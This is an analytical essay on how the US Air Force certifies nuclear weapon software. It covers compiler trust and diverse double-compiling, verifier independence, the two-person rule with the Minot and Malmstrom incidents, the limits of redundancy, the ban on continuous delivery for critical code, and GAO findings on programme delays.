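Developers must obtain compilers in a way that prevents the supplier from inserting malicious code. One way is a blind buy, in which the supplier does not learn that the product is for a nuclear weapon system, so a hostile employee would not know which copy to corrupt. The verifier does not have to check how the developer obtained its compilers if the developer's plan for managing supply chain risks covers its tools, so the quality of that plan matters.

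The verifier reports ordinary errors to the program office but reports apparent sabotage straight to the Safety Center, because an accomplice in the program office could bury the finding or warn the person responsible. But this rule works only if the verifier recognises the sabotage. A careful saboteur would try to make his work look like a slip, such as writing "greater than" where the code should have "greater than or equal to". The verifier might then report it as an ordinary error, and the developer would correct it without anyone investigating who wrote it.

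The U.S. Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Nuclear Design Certification* (2024) looked at how the Air Force had cleared three aircraft, the B-2 bomber and the F-35A and F-15E fighters, for a new nuclear bomb, the B61-12. It found that the service had met all the requirements, but that officials in the F-35 program office had struggled to interpret the rules on the verifier's independence. After some correspondence, the head of the Safety Center's weapons division accepted the verification and issued the certification letter.

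The Inspector General warned that unclear rules could lead to incomplete verification, or to the wrong decision on a future aircraft or missile. It asked the Air Force to explain how to choose a verifier, define each kind of independence, and specify how the verifier may use the main contractor's laboratories, equipment and software. Access to the laboratories is important because the contractor might be the only one with a full set of the aircraft's hardware. A verifier who relies on the contractor's laboratory must also trust its staff not to tamper with the equipment.

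The Air Force agreed to make the changes by April 2025, but its specialists were still rewriting the manual that June. The August 2022 amendments had partly clarified the verifier's independence but did not define financial or technical independence. A program office can comply with a vague rule by describing whatever arrangement it has.

### Can the verifier trust its compiler?

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to defeat source code review in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He imagined altering a compiler so that it recognised the program that checks users' passwords and added a secret password that would always work. Nobody could find the secret password by reading that program's source code, but they could find the alteration in the compiler's source code.

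So Thompson added a second alteration. Programmers normally use an existing compiler to build the next version of that compiler. Thompson's compiler would detect when it was compiling itself and insert both alterations into the new copy. He could then delete them from the source code, which would look clean to a reader even though every later version of the compiler still contained the attack. Thompson had first read of the idea in an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an early operating system.

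This argument applies to the bit-for-bit comparison. The developer and the verifier obtain their tools separately, but the Department of the Air Force wants them to use the same tool chain, because otherwise their programs would not match. If the supplier's compiler already contains an attack, both copies will insert the same hidden function into the programs. The programs will still match, and the function will not appear in the source code.

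Blind buys offer some protection, because a corrupt compiler has to recognise weapon software to attack it, and a supplier who knows nothing about the customer or the code would find it hard to write a test for this. An attacker who had seen the weapon's source code could write one, though, and might plant the alteration in a compiler that thousands of customers use. The verifier might still notice the extra function in the disassembled program or when testing on real hardware. But disassembly is required only "as necessary", and a verifier who sees two identical files has little reason to think it necessary.

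David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, proposed a test for such attacks in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling, and it requires a second compiler from a different source:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the source code of the suspect compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine instructions will differ.
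2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new program bit for bit with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden attack and originally compiled itself under the same conditions, the two should match. If it contains an attack that is not in its source code, they should differ, unless the second compiler inserts the same attack. The second compiler can have flaws and even malicious code, as long as it has no attack that affects this test. Wheeler applied the method to real compilers, including the widely used GNU C compiler, and to one with a deliberately planted attack, which the comparison exposed.

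Diverse double-compiling shows that a compiler matches its source code, not that the source code is harmless. Someone still has to read that code, and a modern compiler can have millions of lines. The verifier would also need to get the code from the supplier, and a commercial supplier may refuse to provide it, especially to a customer who will not disclose the purpose. The Air Force manual does not require the test, but it would be a sensible addition for the compilers that translate nuclear critical software. These compilers change less often than the weapon programs they produce, so one test could serve several releases.

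### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Part of the case for a second team is that it can catch faults the developer misses, but how many it catches depends on whether the two teams' failures are independent. If each team misses one serious fault in ten and their failures are independent, only one in a hundred should get through. If both teams find the same faults difficult, as many as one in ten could get through.

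In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Some engineers at the time proposed making critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program was a simplified part of a missile defence system that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

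Each program had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's. The programs were individually quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

But the programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 130 expected from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Some of the coincidences involved programs from both universities, so distance between the programmers did not remove the problem. The students had sometimes made the same logical error, and in other cases different errors affected the same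 difficult inputs.

Supporters of the voting approach objected that the students had not followed a strict enough development process. The experiment also used only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson cautioned against applying its numbers elsewhere. It did not test reviewers either. An NSCCA verifier reads someone else's code to find faults rather than writing a second version, and may well catch errors that a second programmer would repeat.

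Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that organisational separation is enough. Engineers from two companies may have had the same training and read the same ambiguous specification. Shared weaknesses are more dangerous with sabotage than with accidents, because an insider who knows what his profession tends to overlook can put the fault there. The Air Force could reduce this risk by choosing verifiers whose technical backgrounds and methods of analysis differ from the developer's. Its current rules require the verifier to develop its own sabotage tests, but not to show that those tests would catch anything the developer's tests would miss.

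## What does the two-person rule demand, and how well has it held?

The two-person concept forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a certified critical component. Each of the two people must also know the task well enough to notice at once if the other does something wrong. For software, the rule mainly protects finished releases while people store, carry and install them. While programmers are writing the code, the Air Force relies on records, independent verification and cryptography instead.

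There is no public record of anyone launching or detonating a US nuclear weapon without authority. This is only weak evidence that the two-person rule works, because locks, codes and guards also protect the weapons. Air Force staff must report violations of the rule, but the service does not have to publish the reports, so outsiders cannot work out how often the rule fails.

### Who can be one of the two

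The rules are now in the surety instruction that the Department of the Air Force issued in March 2020 and amended in April 2022. It replaced several older instructions, including the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013). A team consists of at least two people whom the commander has authorised. Their supervisors must verify that each of them:

- holds a certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people for nuclear duties
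- knows the surety requirements of the task
- can promptly detect an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure
- has completed nuclear surety training
- has an assignment to do that task.

The ability to detect a wrong act matters most for software. A guard who watches a technician connect cables inside a missile does not qualify as the second person unless he would recognise a wrong connection. Similarly, someone who cannot read a program cannot usefully watch a programmer change it.

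Staff take the surety training before they start nuclear work and again every 15 months. They must score at least 80% on a closed-book test of 20 or more questions, drawn at random from a bank that the Safety Center has validated. The mandatory topics include security, the two-person concept and hazard reporting. The test can show that someone knows the rules, but not that they would spot a mistake in a particular job. The Air Force relies on the supervisor's judgement for that.

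Under the reliability programme, an official reviews a candidate's background investigation, medical history and personnel record before certifying him, and can withdraw the certification later. The Department of the Air Force says the evaluation is continuous and is meant to protect the nuclear deterrent from insiders. Colleagues and doctors may notice heavy drinking or sudden debts, but a person who hides his loyalties and does his job well is much harder to detect. The programme also assumes the candidate is human, so an AI agent could not be one of the two people the present rule requires.

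Some people start work with an interim certification. Two of them may not form a team, and none of them may fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. This implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone. In that case, the Air Force presumably relies on the pilot's screening and the weapon's locks.

The Air Force also tries to keep detailed knowledge of a weapon's weaknesses separate from physical access to it. The Department of Energy labels sensitive information about how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards "Sigma 14", and nobody with access to that information may join a team that could reach a nuclear weapon. This precaution against experts is useful but hard to copy in software, where the people who understand the code best are usually the ones who have to change it.

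### No-lone zones

A no-lone zone is an area that contains a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, so staff there must apply the two-person concept. Units mark these zones at the internal entrances but not outside, presumably to avoid helping an intruder. The people who control entry cannot form a two-person team with someone inside. A two-person team must escort any visitor who does not qualify, and its members must be able to recognise a wrong act.

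Giving a lone person the opportunity to tamper is a violation, even if he does nothing. Team members may lose sight of each other briefly if constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. If more than two people are keeping watch, one may also use a lavatory inside the zone, as long as the lavatory gives no access to the weapon.

The Department of the Air Force defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity that someone needs to tamper with or damage an item. Neither this definition nor the Defense Department's definition of access fits a programmer who works far from the weapon.

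The Air Force sometimes lets a lock replace the second person. During maintenance at a missile launch control centre, once crews have removed all the critical components, one qualified person may watch a particular door alone. The entrance must have two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. In one version of the procedure, the maintenance team also attaches a numbered seal and confirms its number with people at another site.

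The official purpose of the two-person concept has become more modest. In 2013 the U.S. Air Force wanted it to "make sure that a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act". The current aim is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act, although the glossary still contains a promise that tampering will never go undetected. The newer wording is more realistic, since even an attentive partner can miss something.

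The threat of punishment has become less explicit too. Both the 2013 instruction and the original March 2020 text from the Department of the Air Force included a warning that breaking the main two-person provisions would violate Article 92 of the military criminal code, which covers disobedience. The opening of the 2022 text no longer includes that warning. Commanders can presumably still discipline offenders, but a reader of the new text might not realise how serious a breach is.

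### Seals and tamper detection

Some items do not need two people watching them constantly if they are sealed. A wire seal holds a switch, cover or lever in place. Some wire seals are soft metal that staff stamp with a controlled die, and others are self-locking and carry a unique number. Staff may use wire seals only in no-lone zones. For critical components in storage or transit, the National Security Agency develops more sophisticated tamper detection indicators, which show whether someone has activated a component or reached its interior.

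Only two-person teams may install seals and verify that they are intact. The people who install seals may not also store and account for unused ones, which makes it harder to replace a broken seal unnoticed. If a seal breaks or looks suspicious, the unit must keep control of the system, investigate, and check the system's integrity before resealing it. Accidental breaks during authorised work do not need a mishap report.

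A seal cannot prevent tampering, and it can reveal only tampering that happens after someone attaches it. If a disc already contained sabotaged code when the team sealed its container, the seal would still be intact when the disc reached the missile.

### Two rules that are easy to confuse with it

Two-person integrity is the corresponding rule for cryptographic keys. The Committee on National Security Systems sets security policy for sensitive US government systems, and its glossary defines two-person integrity as a way of storing and handling certain keys so that nobody can access them alone. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to detect incorrect security procedures.

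The main danger with a key is copying. A technician who damages a missile part usually leaves evidence, but someone who photographs a key may leave none, and nobody can undo the disclosure. For similar reasons, the Air Force does not allow tamper indicators to replace two-person control of a component if an operational launch code that staff cannot overwrite has passed through it.

Keys also matter for software updates. A weapon system may accept any release with a valid digital signature, so anyone who can use the signing key could make malicious code look official. The Department of the Air Force accepts digital signatures as protection for software in transit, but its chapter on transit does not specify who may hold the signing key or whether two people must use it together. Other rules on cryptographic material may cover this.

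The software manual also requires "two distinct human affirmations" before a program sends the final signal to launch or release a weapon. These are two separate actions that an operator could not perform by accident, such as prearming the weapon and then releasing it. One person can perform both, so the requirement guards against an operator launching or releasing a weapon by accident but not against one who does so deliberately.

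Designers need additional safeguards to stop a lone operator. On some aircraft, a separate consent function gives two people control over unlocking the release system and prearming the weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that crews in missile silos have to turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn in the short time allowed.

### How far does the rule reach into software?

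Software can be a critical component. The U.S. Air Force's *Critical Components* (1993) allowed safety officials to designate hardware, software, storage media and code devices as critical, and the current instruction still refers to critical software components. Once certified for operational use, a critical component must stay under two-person control or in approved storage. Two-person control may begin at production or at a later point chosen by the Air Force.

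Approved storage can be a reinforced concrete vault or a secure container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance needs two padlocks that no individual can open alone, or a lock with two separate combinations. Motion and door detectors must report independently to a remote post staffed at all times. The unit can instead protect the component with tamper detection indicators. A component protected in transit by either a two-person team or approved indicators must go through the Defense Department's courier service.

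The rules rightly require staff to decertify an improperly stored critical component unless investigators positively rule out tampering. Before installing any component that has been outside two-person control, staff must also retest it. The Department of the Air Force tells program managers to write procedures for retesting hardware, but does not mention software in the same paragraph. The obvious equivalent for software is to compare the copy with the certified version, or to discard it and load a fresh copy.

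The software manual's rules for moving critical software rely on technology rather than on pairs of people. When a release travels by radio or over a network outside the weapon system's immediate control, the developer must protect it with encryption, digital signatures or a similar method. The Safety Center prefers encryption, and the National Security Agency should approve the method. The requirement does not apply if the weapon system stores the software in a form nobody can corrupt and verifies it at every restart.

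For rewritable media such as flash drives, the developer may use encryption, signatures or "complex hashes". A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A hash alone is the weakest of these options because an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the hash with a matching one. It helps only if the recipient gets the correct hash separately. A signature solves this problem as long as the attacker does not have the signing key.

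The developer can also use write-once discs. He must record on a fresh disc in a single session and close it so that nobody can add anything later. He must then compare the disc with the original bit for bit, using different software from the program that recorded it, because a corrupt recording program could falsely report a match. A closed disc is hard to alter, but an insider could still swap it for another. The Department of the Air Force's rules on these discs do not require a second person for the recording or the comparison.

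When the software reaches the weapon system, the system must treat the load as failed until it receives confirmation of success, and must report the result to the crew. It must also use a method such as secure boot, in which a trusted component checks each program before allowing it to run. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its code while running, it must return to a safe state.

The table shows where the published rules put two people and where they depend on other controls.

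| Step | Main control | Must two people be present? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and changing the code | Secure records of who changed what | Not specified |
| Independent verification | A separate organisation, with NSCCA for the most critical code | Not specified |
| Recording a write-once disc | Bit-for-bit comparison with the original | Not specified |
| Sending a release over a network or by radio | Encryption, signatures or similar | Not specified |
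| Storing a certified critical component | Two-person team, approved vault or container, or tamper indicators | Only if the unit chooses this method |
| Transporting a certified critical component | Courier service with a two-person team or tamper indicators | Only if the unit chooses this method |
| Installing software in a no-lone zone | Two-person team and automatic checks | Yes |
| Starting the software | Secure boot or a similar method | No |

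The protection is therefore weakest while programmers are writing the code, when one person can affect every missile that will receive the release. Two maintainers can confirm that the disc is the right one, the seal is unbroken and the software loaded successfully, but they cannot tell whether the certified code contains a hidden function. Only the developer's colleagues and the independent verifier have a realistic chance of finding one.

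### How much does a second person reduce the risk?

Suppose one person in 1,000 is corrupt, and any corrupt person working alone would succeed. If a second person must be present and the two are corrupt independently of each other, the chance that both are corrupt is one in a million, so the second person makes the system 1,000 times safer.

But a corrupt person can bribe, threaten, deceive or persuade his partner. If the partner goes along one time in ten, the risk is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than if the two people became corrupt independently. The table compares several assumptions. The numbers are illustrations, because nobody has published a reliable rate of corruption among nuclear personnel.

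| Assumption | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One person works alone | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both members of a pair are corrupt, independently | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One particular member is corrupt and the other goes along one time in ten | 1/1,000 × 1/10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either member may be the instigator, and the other goes along one time in ten | About 2 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 | About 1 in 5,000 |
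| One particular member is corrupt, and his honest partner misses half of all sabotage | 1/1,000 × 1/2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One particular member is corrupt, and three others must each go along, one time in ten | 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The honest partner who misses half of all sabotage is probably the most relevant case for software. He would never agree to a crime, but he only halves the risk. Better personnel screening would not help him spot more sabotage, so the Air Force would gain more by giving him smaller and simpler changes to check.

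The calculation with four people resembles a precaution called split handling. The Air Force has sometimes divided a launch function between two or more components, and under split handling no individual or two-person team may have access to all of them. Split knowledge applies the same restriction to information. A corrupt pair would then have to recruit someone else. The benefit may be smaller than in the table, because a person may find it easier to join in once two or three colleagues already have.

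The one-in-a-million figure also depends on who chooses the pairs. In a workforce of 1,000, with one person in 1,000 corrupt on average, there is about a 26% chance that at least two people are corrupt. Those two will seldom work together if supervisors assign partners at random, but they may be able to arrange it if staff can choose partners or swap shifts.

### Minot, 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mounted 12 cruise missiles on a B-52 bomber. The missiles were due to go to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement, without nuclear warheads, but six still had them. The bomber stood overnight at Minot, flew to Louisiana the next day and waited there for hours before a ground crew discovered the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody responsible for the weapons knew where they were.

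Several groups could have prevented the flight. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, towed them and loaded them all failed to check them properly. A navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, and those had no warheads. The Air Force's investigation found that staff had come to rely on an informal schedule instead of the official system for tracking the missiles.

The failures at Minot were connected, as were those of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Each crew had reason to believe the missiles were harmless, partly because an earlier crew had already passed them on, and a second person adds little protection when both people start with the same false belief.

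The mistake also meant that nobody applied the two-person concept or guarded the bomber as a nuclear-armed aircraft, because nobody thought it was one. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force relieved four senior officers of their commands and decertified a bomb wing from its wartime mission. The Air Force also decided to put placards on non-nuclear weapons to show their status.

Minot was an accident, so it doesn't show how well the rule resists a conspiracy. It also involved missiles, not software. A similar mix-up between two versions of a program should be easier to catch, since a computer can check every copy against the certified one. The closer parallel is a software change that officials wrongly classify as harmless. It would skip the strict checks, just as the B-52 had no special guard because no one realized it was carrying nuclear weapons.

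### Malmstrom, 2014

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had texted the answers to colleagues, and others knew but did not report it. The Air Force first named 34 officers as suspects, and the number soon rose to about 90, nearly half of the launch officers at the base. Investigators came across the messages while looking into illegal drugs.

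These officers had passed the reliability screening, and they worked in pairs in the launch centres. The pass mark was 90%, but many believed their commanders expected a perfect score and would hold anything less against them. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that the officers had cheated to get 100%, not to pass. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at the base.

The two-person concept requires each member to report the other, but at Malmstrom dozens of officers failed to report colleagues for sharing test answers. The scandal shows that loyalty among colleagues can defeat a reporting rule, so the figure of one in ten for the chance that a second person goes along may look optimistic. However, sharing answers seemed minor to many of those involved, and there is no evidence that they would also have helped with an unauthorised launch.

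The cheating also weakened the assurance that each officer could recognise a wrong act, since the tests were one way of checking this. An officer who copied the answers may have known the procedures well, but his commander could no longer tell from the score.

None of the officers was writing or checking code, but software teams face similar temptations. Two programmers with a deadline may approve each other's changes without reading them, and both would see this as a favour rather than sabotage. The records would show two approvals for every change, and a saboteur on the team could rely on a colleague's approval.

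### Does redundancy make people careless?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a dangerous system less safe. He was writing about the security of nuclear facilities, where a common response to a threat is to add more guards. He gave three reasons for doubt:

- An extra element can cause a failure that affects all the others. An additional guard, for example, may be an insider.
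- People may do less because they expect someone else to do the work.
- An organisation that feels safer may take greater risks.

An additional insider is less of a danger under the two-person rule than among guards. If any one of ten guards could let a thief in, hiring ten more roughly doubles the chance that someone will. Requiring two people to act together lowers the risk, because one corrupt person is no longer enough. But it also means more people need access, and each may learn something useful to an attacker.

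Sagan's point about shirking is harder to answer. It fits the Minot incident well, where each crew could assume that others had checked the missiles or would do so later. In software, a developer may test less carefully because an independent verifier will look at the code, and the verifier may spend less time on parts the developer has tested heavily. Organisational independence does not prevent this, because each side can do less without talking to the other.

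The political scientist Todd La Porte disputed Sagan's wider pessimism in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), a reply to Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). La Porte's group had studied organisations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. He objected that Sagan had turned this research into a theory that good organisation can prevent accidents. La Porte said the group had never claimed this; it had described how certain organisations managed to work so reliably. Those organisations combined overlapping checks with intensive training and rewards for people who reported their own mistakes.

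This reply seems right, but it means the two-person rule depends on conditions that the rule cannot create. At Malmstrom, officers were trained and worked in pairs, but their commanders' attitude to test scores encouraged them to hide weaknesses.

An organisation can measure some kinds of shirking. It can plant a wrong disc in a maintenance exercise or a harmless fault in a test release, and count how often the second person notices. Software is well suited to this because a tester can plant hundreds of faults and remove them all before release. Such tests would measure how much sabotage an honest partner misses, but they could not show whether the partner would report a friend.

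## Can a nuclear weapon system take continuous software updates?

A nuclear weapon system can take continuous updates to some of its software, but not to the part that matters most for safety. Under rules that the Department of the Air Force added in August 2022, program offices may not use continuous delivery for nuclear critical software. They may use it for other software in the same aircraft or missile if they isolate the nuclear critical software so that no update can affect it.

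Continuous delivery means releasing software to users often, through a largely automated pipeline. A programmer submits a change, the pipeline tests it, and if it passes, users may receive it the same day. Two common forms are DevOps, which combines writing and running software in one process, and DevSecOps, which adds security checks. A weapon system could benefit from this method because users get corrections quickly and reviewers can understand a small change more easily than a large one. But an insider who got a harmful change past the automated tests could spread it to the whole force within a day.

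### Why critical software takes a slower route

The ban only stops critical software from going straight to an operational unit once it passes its tests. Developers may still write the software in short cycles, as in the Agile method, or plan everything in advance. The manual requires frequent automated tests of each small piece of code before developers combine the pieces.

One reason is that approving critical components separately, like approving partial releases, would miss dangers in how they interact. For example, one program might repeat the crew's consent signal every second, while another makes the weapon safe if it receives no signal for two seconds. A programmer might lengthen that wait to a minute so that brief faults do not interrupt a mission. Each program could still pass its own tests, but if the first program failed, the weapon would stay ready for up to a minute.

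The other reason is that continuous delivery relies on tests controlled by the developer or the program office. According to the manual, it assumes that three kinds of check are sufficient: the developer's own tests, the automated tests in the release process, and any extra checks the program office orders, such as flight tests. The Air Force considers this contrary to Defense Department policy, which calls for additional safeguards on nuclear weapons. Automatic release would bypass both the independent verifier and the offices that oversee certification.

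A verifier inside the pipeline could run its own secret tests on every release and tell the developer only whether the software passed. This would help against honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could submit slightly different versions and learn from the results what the tests detect. Weekly releases would give the developer 52 results a year. An NSCCA, the strictest verification, also requires people to read the changed code, which they cannot do overnight.

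The Air Force also points out that US and European aviation regulators and the US nuclear power regulator use independent verification. The requirement is therefore not unique to weapons, though these examples don't show that verification has to be slow.

The ban applies to all software that needs an NSCCA or an NSATE, the less strict independent check. So even programs that only carry targeting data, or test important components before use, are excluded from continuous delivery.

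The rules on continuous delivery also contain no exception for urgent security repairs. A weakness in critical software would remain while its repair went through certification. This is defensible as long as the critical software is isolated enough that an attacker cannot easily reach it, since a saboteur could exploit a faster process for emergencies. But if an attacker could already reach the weakness, the delay might be the greater danger, and the program office would need a way to restrict the system until the repair was ready.

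### Keeping the critical part out of reach

The Department of the Air Force sets out a framework that program offices should follow to update the remaining software continuously.

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The critical software runs on its own processor, or in memory that the operating system keeps separate | An update that overwrites critical code or data |
| It accepts no data or commands from continuously delivered software | A false or malformed message |
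| It sends out status information automatically, never on request | A flood of requests, or an attack hidden in one |
| Status information travels over a one-way link | Any message coming back |
| It encrypts critical signals that leave its control, and outside software cannot decrypt them | Reading a signal or forging a new one |
| The release process cannot change the critical software or put unknown code in its memory | A pipeline that installs something in the wrong place |
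| Automated regression tests run on every release | Unexpected effects on critical signals |

For example, a program that records faults for a bomber's mechanics could run on its own processor and get an update every week. The weapons computer would send it a list of faults every second over a one-way link, so the program could not ask for more detail or confirm that the list arrived. If a message got lost, the program would have to wait for the next one. But a malicious update to the program would have no way to send anything to the weapons computer.

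The one-way link may be the hardest condition to meet in an old aircraft. Many military aircraft connect their equipment through a shared data bus, on which a controller determines when each device transmits. The manual warns that "moderated buses are not one-way", which presumably refers to this arrangement. A program office might have to install new wiring before it could update even harmless software continuously. The designers of a new aircraft, such as the B-21 bomber, have had the chance to plan the separation from the start.

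The first release still has to go through the full certification process. The independent verifier reviews the design to confirm that continuously delivered software cannot affect the critical software. It also reviews the regression testing process and the release process, the latter of which needs the Safety Center's approval. If the verifier and the Safety Center are satisfied, the Safety Center should allow regular updates without certifying each one. The program office has to return to the certification process if it changes the critical software itself.

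The regression tests must also cover the hardware that the two kinds of software share, such as network controllers. If the tests take too long, the program office should add resources rather than cut tests to meet a deadline. Otherwise, a team under pressure may drop the slowest tests, which may be the most thorough.

However, the verifier does not have to review every later change to the testing process. An insider could wait until the verifier had approved the process and then loosen one test. The next harmful update would pass automatically, and the records would show a successful test. The Air Force could close most of this gap by requiring someone outside the developer's organisation to approve any change that removes or weakens a test.

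Encryption still does not stop outside software from discarding a safing command. The manual describes a device that would help, though it is intended to reduce the danger from unreliable software. A small, dedicated processor sits between the main processor and a critical function and monitors for a regular "keep alive" message. If the messages stop for a set time, it switches off all the critical functions. If the network carried these messages too, a relay that blocked all traffic would make the weapon safe, but one that blocked only the safing command would be harder to defeat.

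The partition also cannot prevent an update from influencing the crew. An updated navigation display might send nothing to the weapons computer but show the aircraft or target in the wrong place. The crew could then enter the wrong coordinates, and the weapons computer would treat their action as genuine human intent. Designers can reduce this risk by giving crews an independent source to check, but a one-way link does not reduce it. Officials deciding what counts as non-critical should therefore consider how people will use the information as well as where the data go.

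### When harmless updates add up

The Safety Center may require an NSCCA or NSATE of critical software that hasn't changed, because of accumulated changes to the software around it. The verifier originally concluded that nothing outside the critical part could affect it, but only for the design it examined. After a hundred updates, little of the surrounding software may be the same.

Small software updates can together cause a failure even if a reviewer would probably have approved each one. For example, a safing command might have to arrive within 50 milliseconds through a network controller that also carries other traffic. At first it takes 10 milliseconds in normal use and 20 in an emergency, when many components report faults at once. Each of the next 20 updates sends slightly more data and adds one millisecond to the normal delay. The command now takes 30 milliseconds in normal use,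 so it still passes a test that uses normal traffic. If an emergency still doubles the delay, the command takes 60 milliseconds and arrives too late.

Frequent releases also give the tests more chances to miss something. If each release had one chance in 1,000 of introducing a dangerous interaction that the automated tests did not catch, the chance of at least one such interaction in *n* releases would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For weekly releases over five years, *n* is 260 and the chance is about 23%. For annual releases over the same period, it is about 0.5%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of slow releases, because an annual release would contain many more changes and be more likely to go wrong. Even so, tests that are reliable enough for one release may not be reliable enough for several hundred.

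The Department of the Air Force sets no number of changes or period of time after which the Safety Center must conduct another review. A new review depends on someone noticing that the changes have become significant, and the Safety Center no longer has to certify each update. It receives the results of regression tests, but in the example of the safing command every test would pass. A fixed limit would be safer, such as requiring the program office to request a new review every two years or after 50 releases, whichever comes first.

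### What has delayed the nuclear programmes?

Certification does not appear to be the main obstacle to modern software in nuclear weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined several nuclear weapon programmes, and the delays it describes have mostly had causes other than certification.

| Programme | Estimated cost | Delay | Problems reported |
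|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel missile | At least $141 billion | First flight about four years late, in March 2028 | Slow software development, unfinished software design |
| New engines for the B-52 | More than $15.4 billion, up over 38% since 2018 | Almost five years late entering service, in 2033 | Faulty engine inlet design, late contractor proposals |
| New radar for the B-52 | More than $2.9 billion, up over 30% since 2021 | About three and a half years late entering service, in 2030 | Long waits for radars, late laboratory parts, underestimated installation time |

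Sentinel, which is due to replace the Minuteman III missile, has the most serious software problem. Development began in September 2020, and the programme exceeded the cost limits set by Congress in January 2024, according to GAO's timeline. Air Force Times (2026) reported that the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment then withdrew the programme's development approval. In February 2026 GAO found that the Air Force and its contractor had not finalised the software design or the metrics for software development, and were replanning the delivery schedule.

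The Air Force is more optimistic. It told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the first flight could be in 2027 and that it would finish restructuring the programme by the end of 2026. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Delivering deterrence* cites the qualification of the missile's first stage in March 2025 and a completed design review of the launch support system as evidence of progress. Neither milestone resolves GAO's concern about the missile's software. In July, ExchangeMonitor's *GAO* (2026) reported that GAO still saw significant cost, schedule and design challenges.

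Nuclear certification could add to Sentinel's delay even if it did not cause it. The program office cannot finish tracing the critical signals while the design is still changing, and the Safety Center certifies only complete releases. Late software therefore delays the end of certification even if the checks take no longer than planned. It also puts pressure on the verifier, which may be the last organisation still working.

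Some of this work can begin early, because the verifier may submit its findings several times during development. This can shorten the wait at the end, but not by much if the developer keeps redesigning the critical part.

Meanwhile, the Air Force has to keep the old missile, Minuteman III, working. It had planned to start the transition to Sentinel in fiscal year 2025, but put this on hold during the restructuring. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) reports that the Air Force had not developed a risk management plan for the transition.

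The problem with the B-52 is instead that the Air Force is changing much of the aircraft at once. It is running 13 upgrades for its 76 bombers at a total cost of about $21 billion. GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026) found cost, schedule or performance problems in ten of the upgrades. It does not list nuclear certification among the causes of the engine and radar delays. That does not rule out certification as a cause, because the public version omits schedule information that the Defense Department considered sensitive.

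The upgrades also depend on each other. The engine programme now assumes the aircraft will already have the new radar and two new communications systems. If one of these is late or its design changes, the engine programme may have to revise its existing certification evidence. The radar programme plans to start production after only two of 18 planned months of flight testing. If later flights reveal a fault in software that the Safety Center has already certified, the repair will have to go through certification as a new change. GAO warned that starting production with so little testing could lead to costly rework, though it was not writing about certification.

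The F-35 program office had difficulty with the rules on the verifier's independence, which is some direct evidence of trouble with certification itself. But the Inspector General proposed clarifying the rules rather than weakening them.

Conventional weapon programmes, which do not need nuclear certification, offer a rough comparison, and they are often slow too. Major weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Army's hypersonic missile programme uses Agile and DevSecOps, but its first battery is more than two years late after quality problems with the launcher and missile. The developers of the Army's augmented-reality headset used DevOps and reported meeting all their current software requirements. But the Army put almost 10,000 headsets in storage because soldiers found them hard to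 wear and no better than the equipment they had.

These cases show that fast software methods cannot make up for poor hardware, and that a programme can be late even without nuclear certification. They do not show that certification adds little time. A better test would compare similar software changes with and without certification, for instance on an aircraft that flies both conventional and nuclear missions.

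GAO urges the Defense Department to start with a "minimum viable product", a first version with only the most necessary functions, and to improve it in stages. A small first version can still be complete, so this approach can be compatible with the Safety Center's refusal to certify partial releases. A program office could follow both by putting the critical functions in the first release, keeping them stable, and making most later improvements outside the partition. Most of the certification work would then be on the part that changes least.

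### The unfinished rewrite

In June 2025, more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, other government bodies and industry met for three days to rewrite the manual, Segura reported. They met at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico, according to the caption of an official photograph, Catanach's *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (2025).

The new edition of the manual was due in 2025, but in July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2022 text, so the ban on continuous delivery of critical software was apparently still in force.

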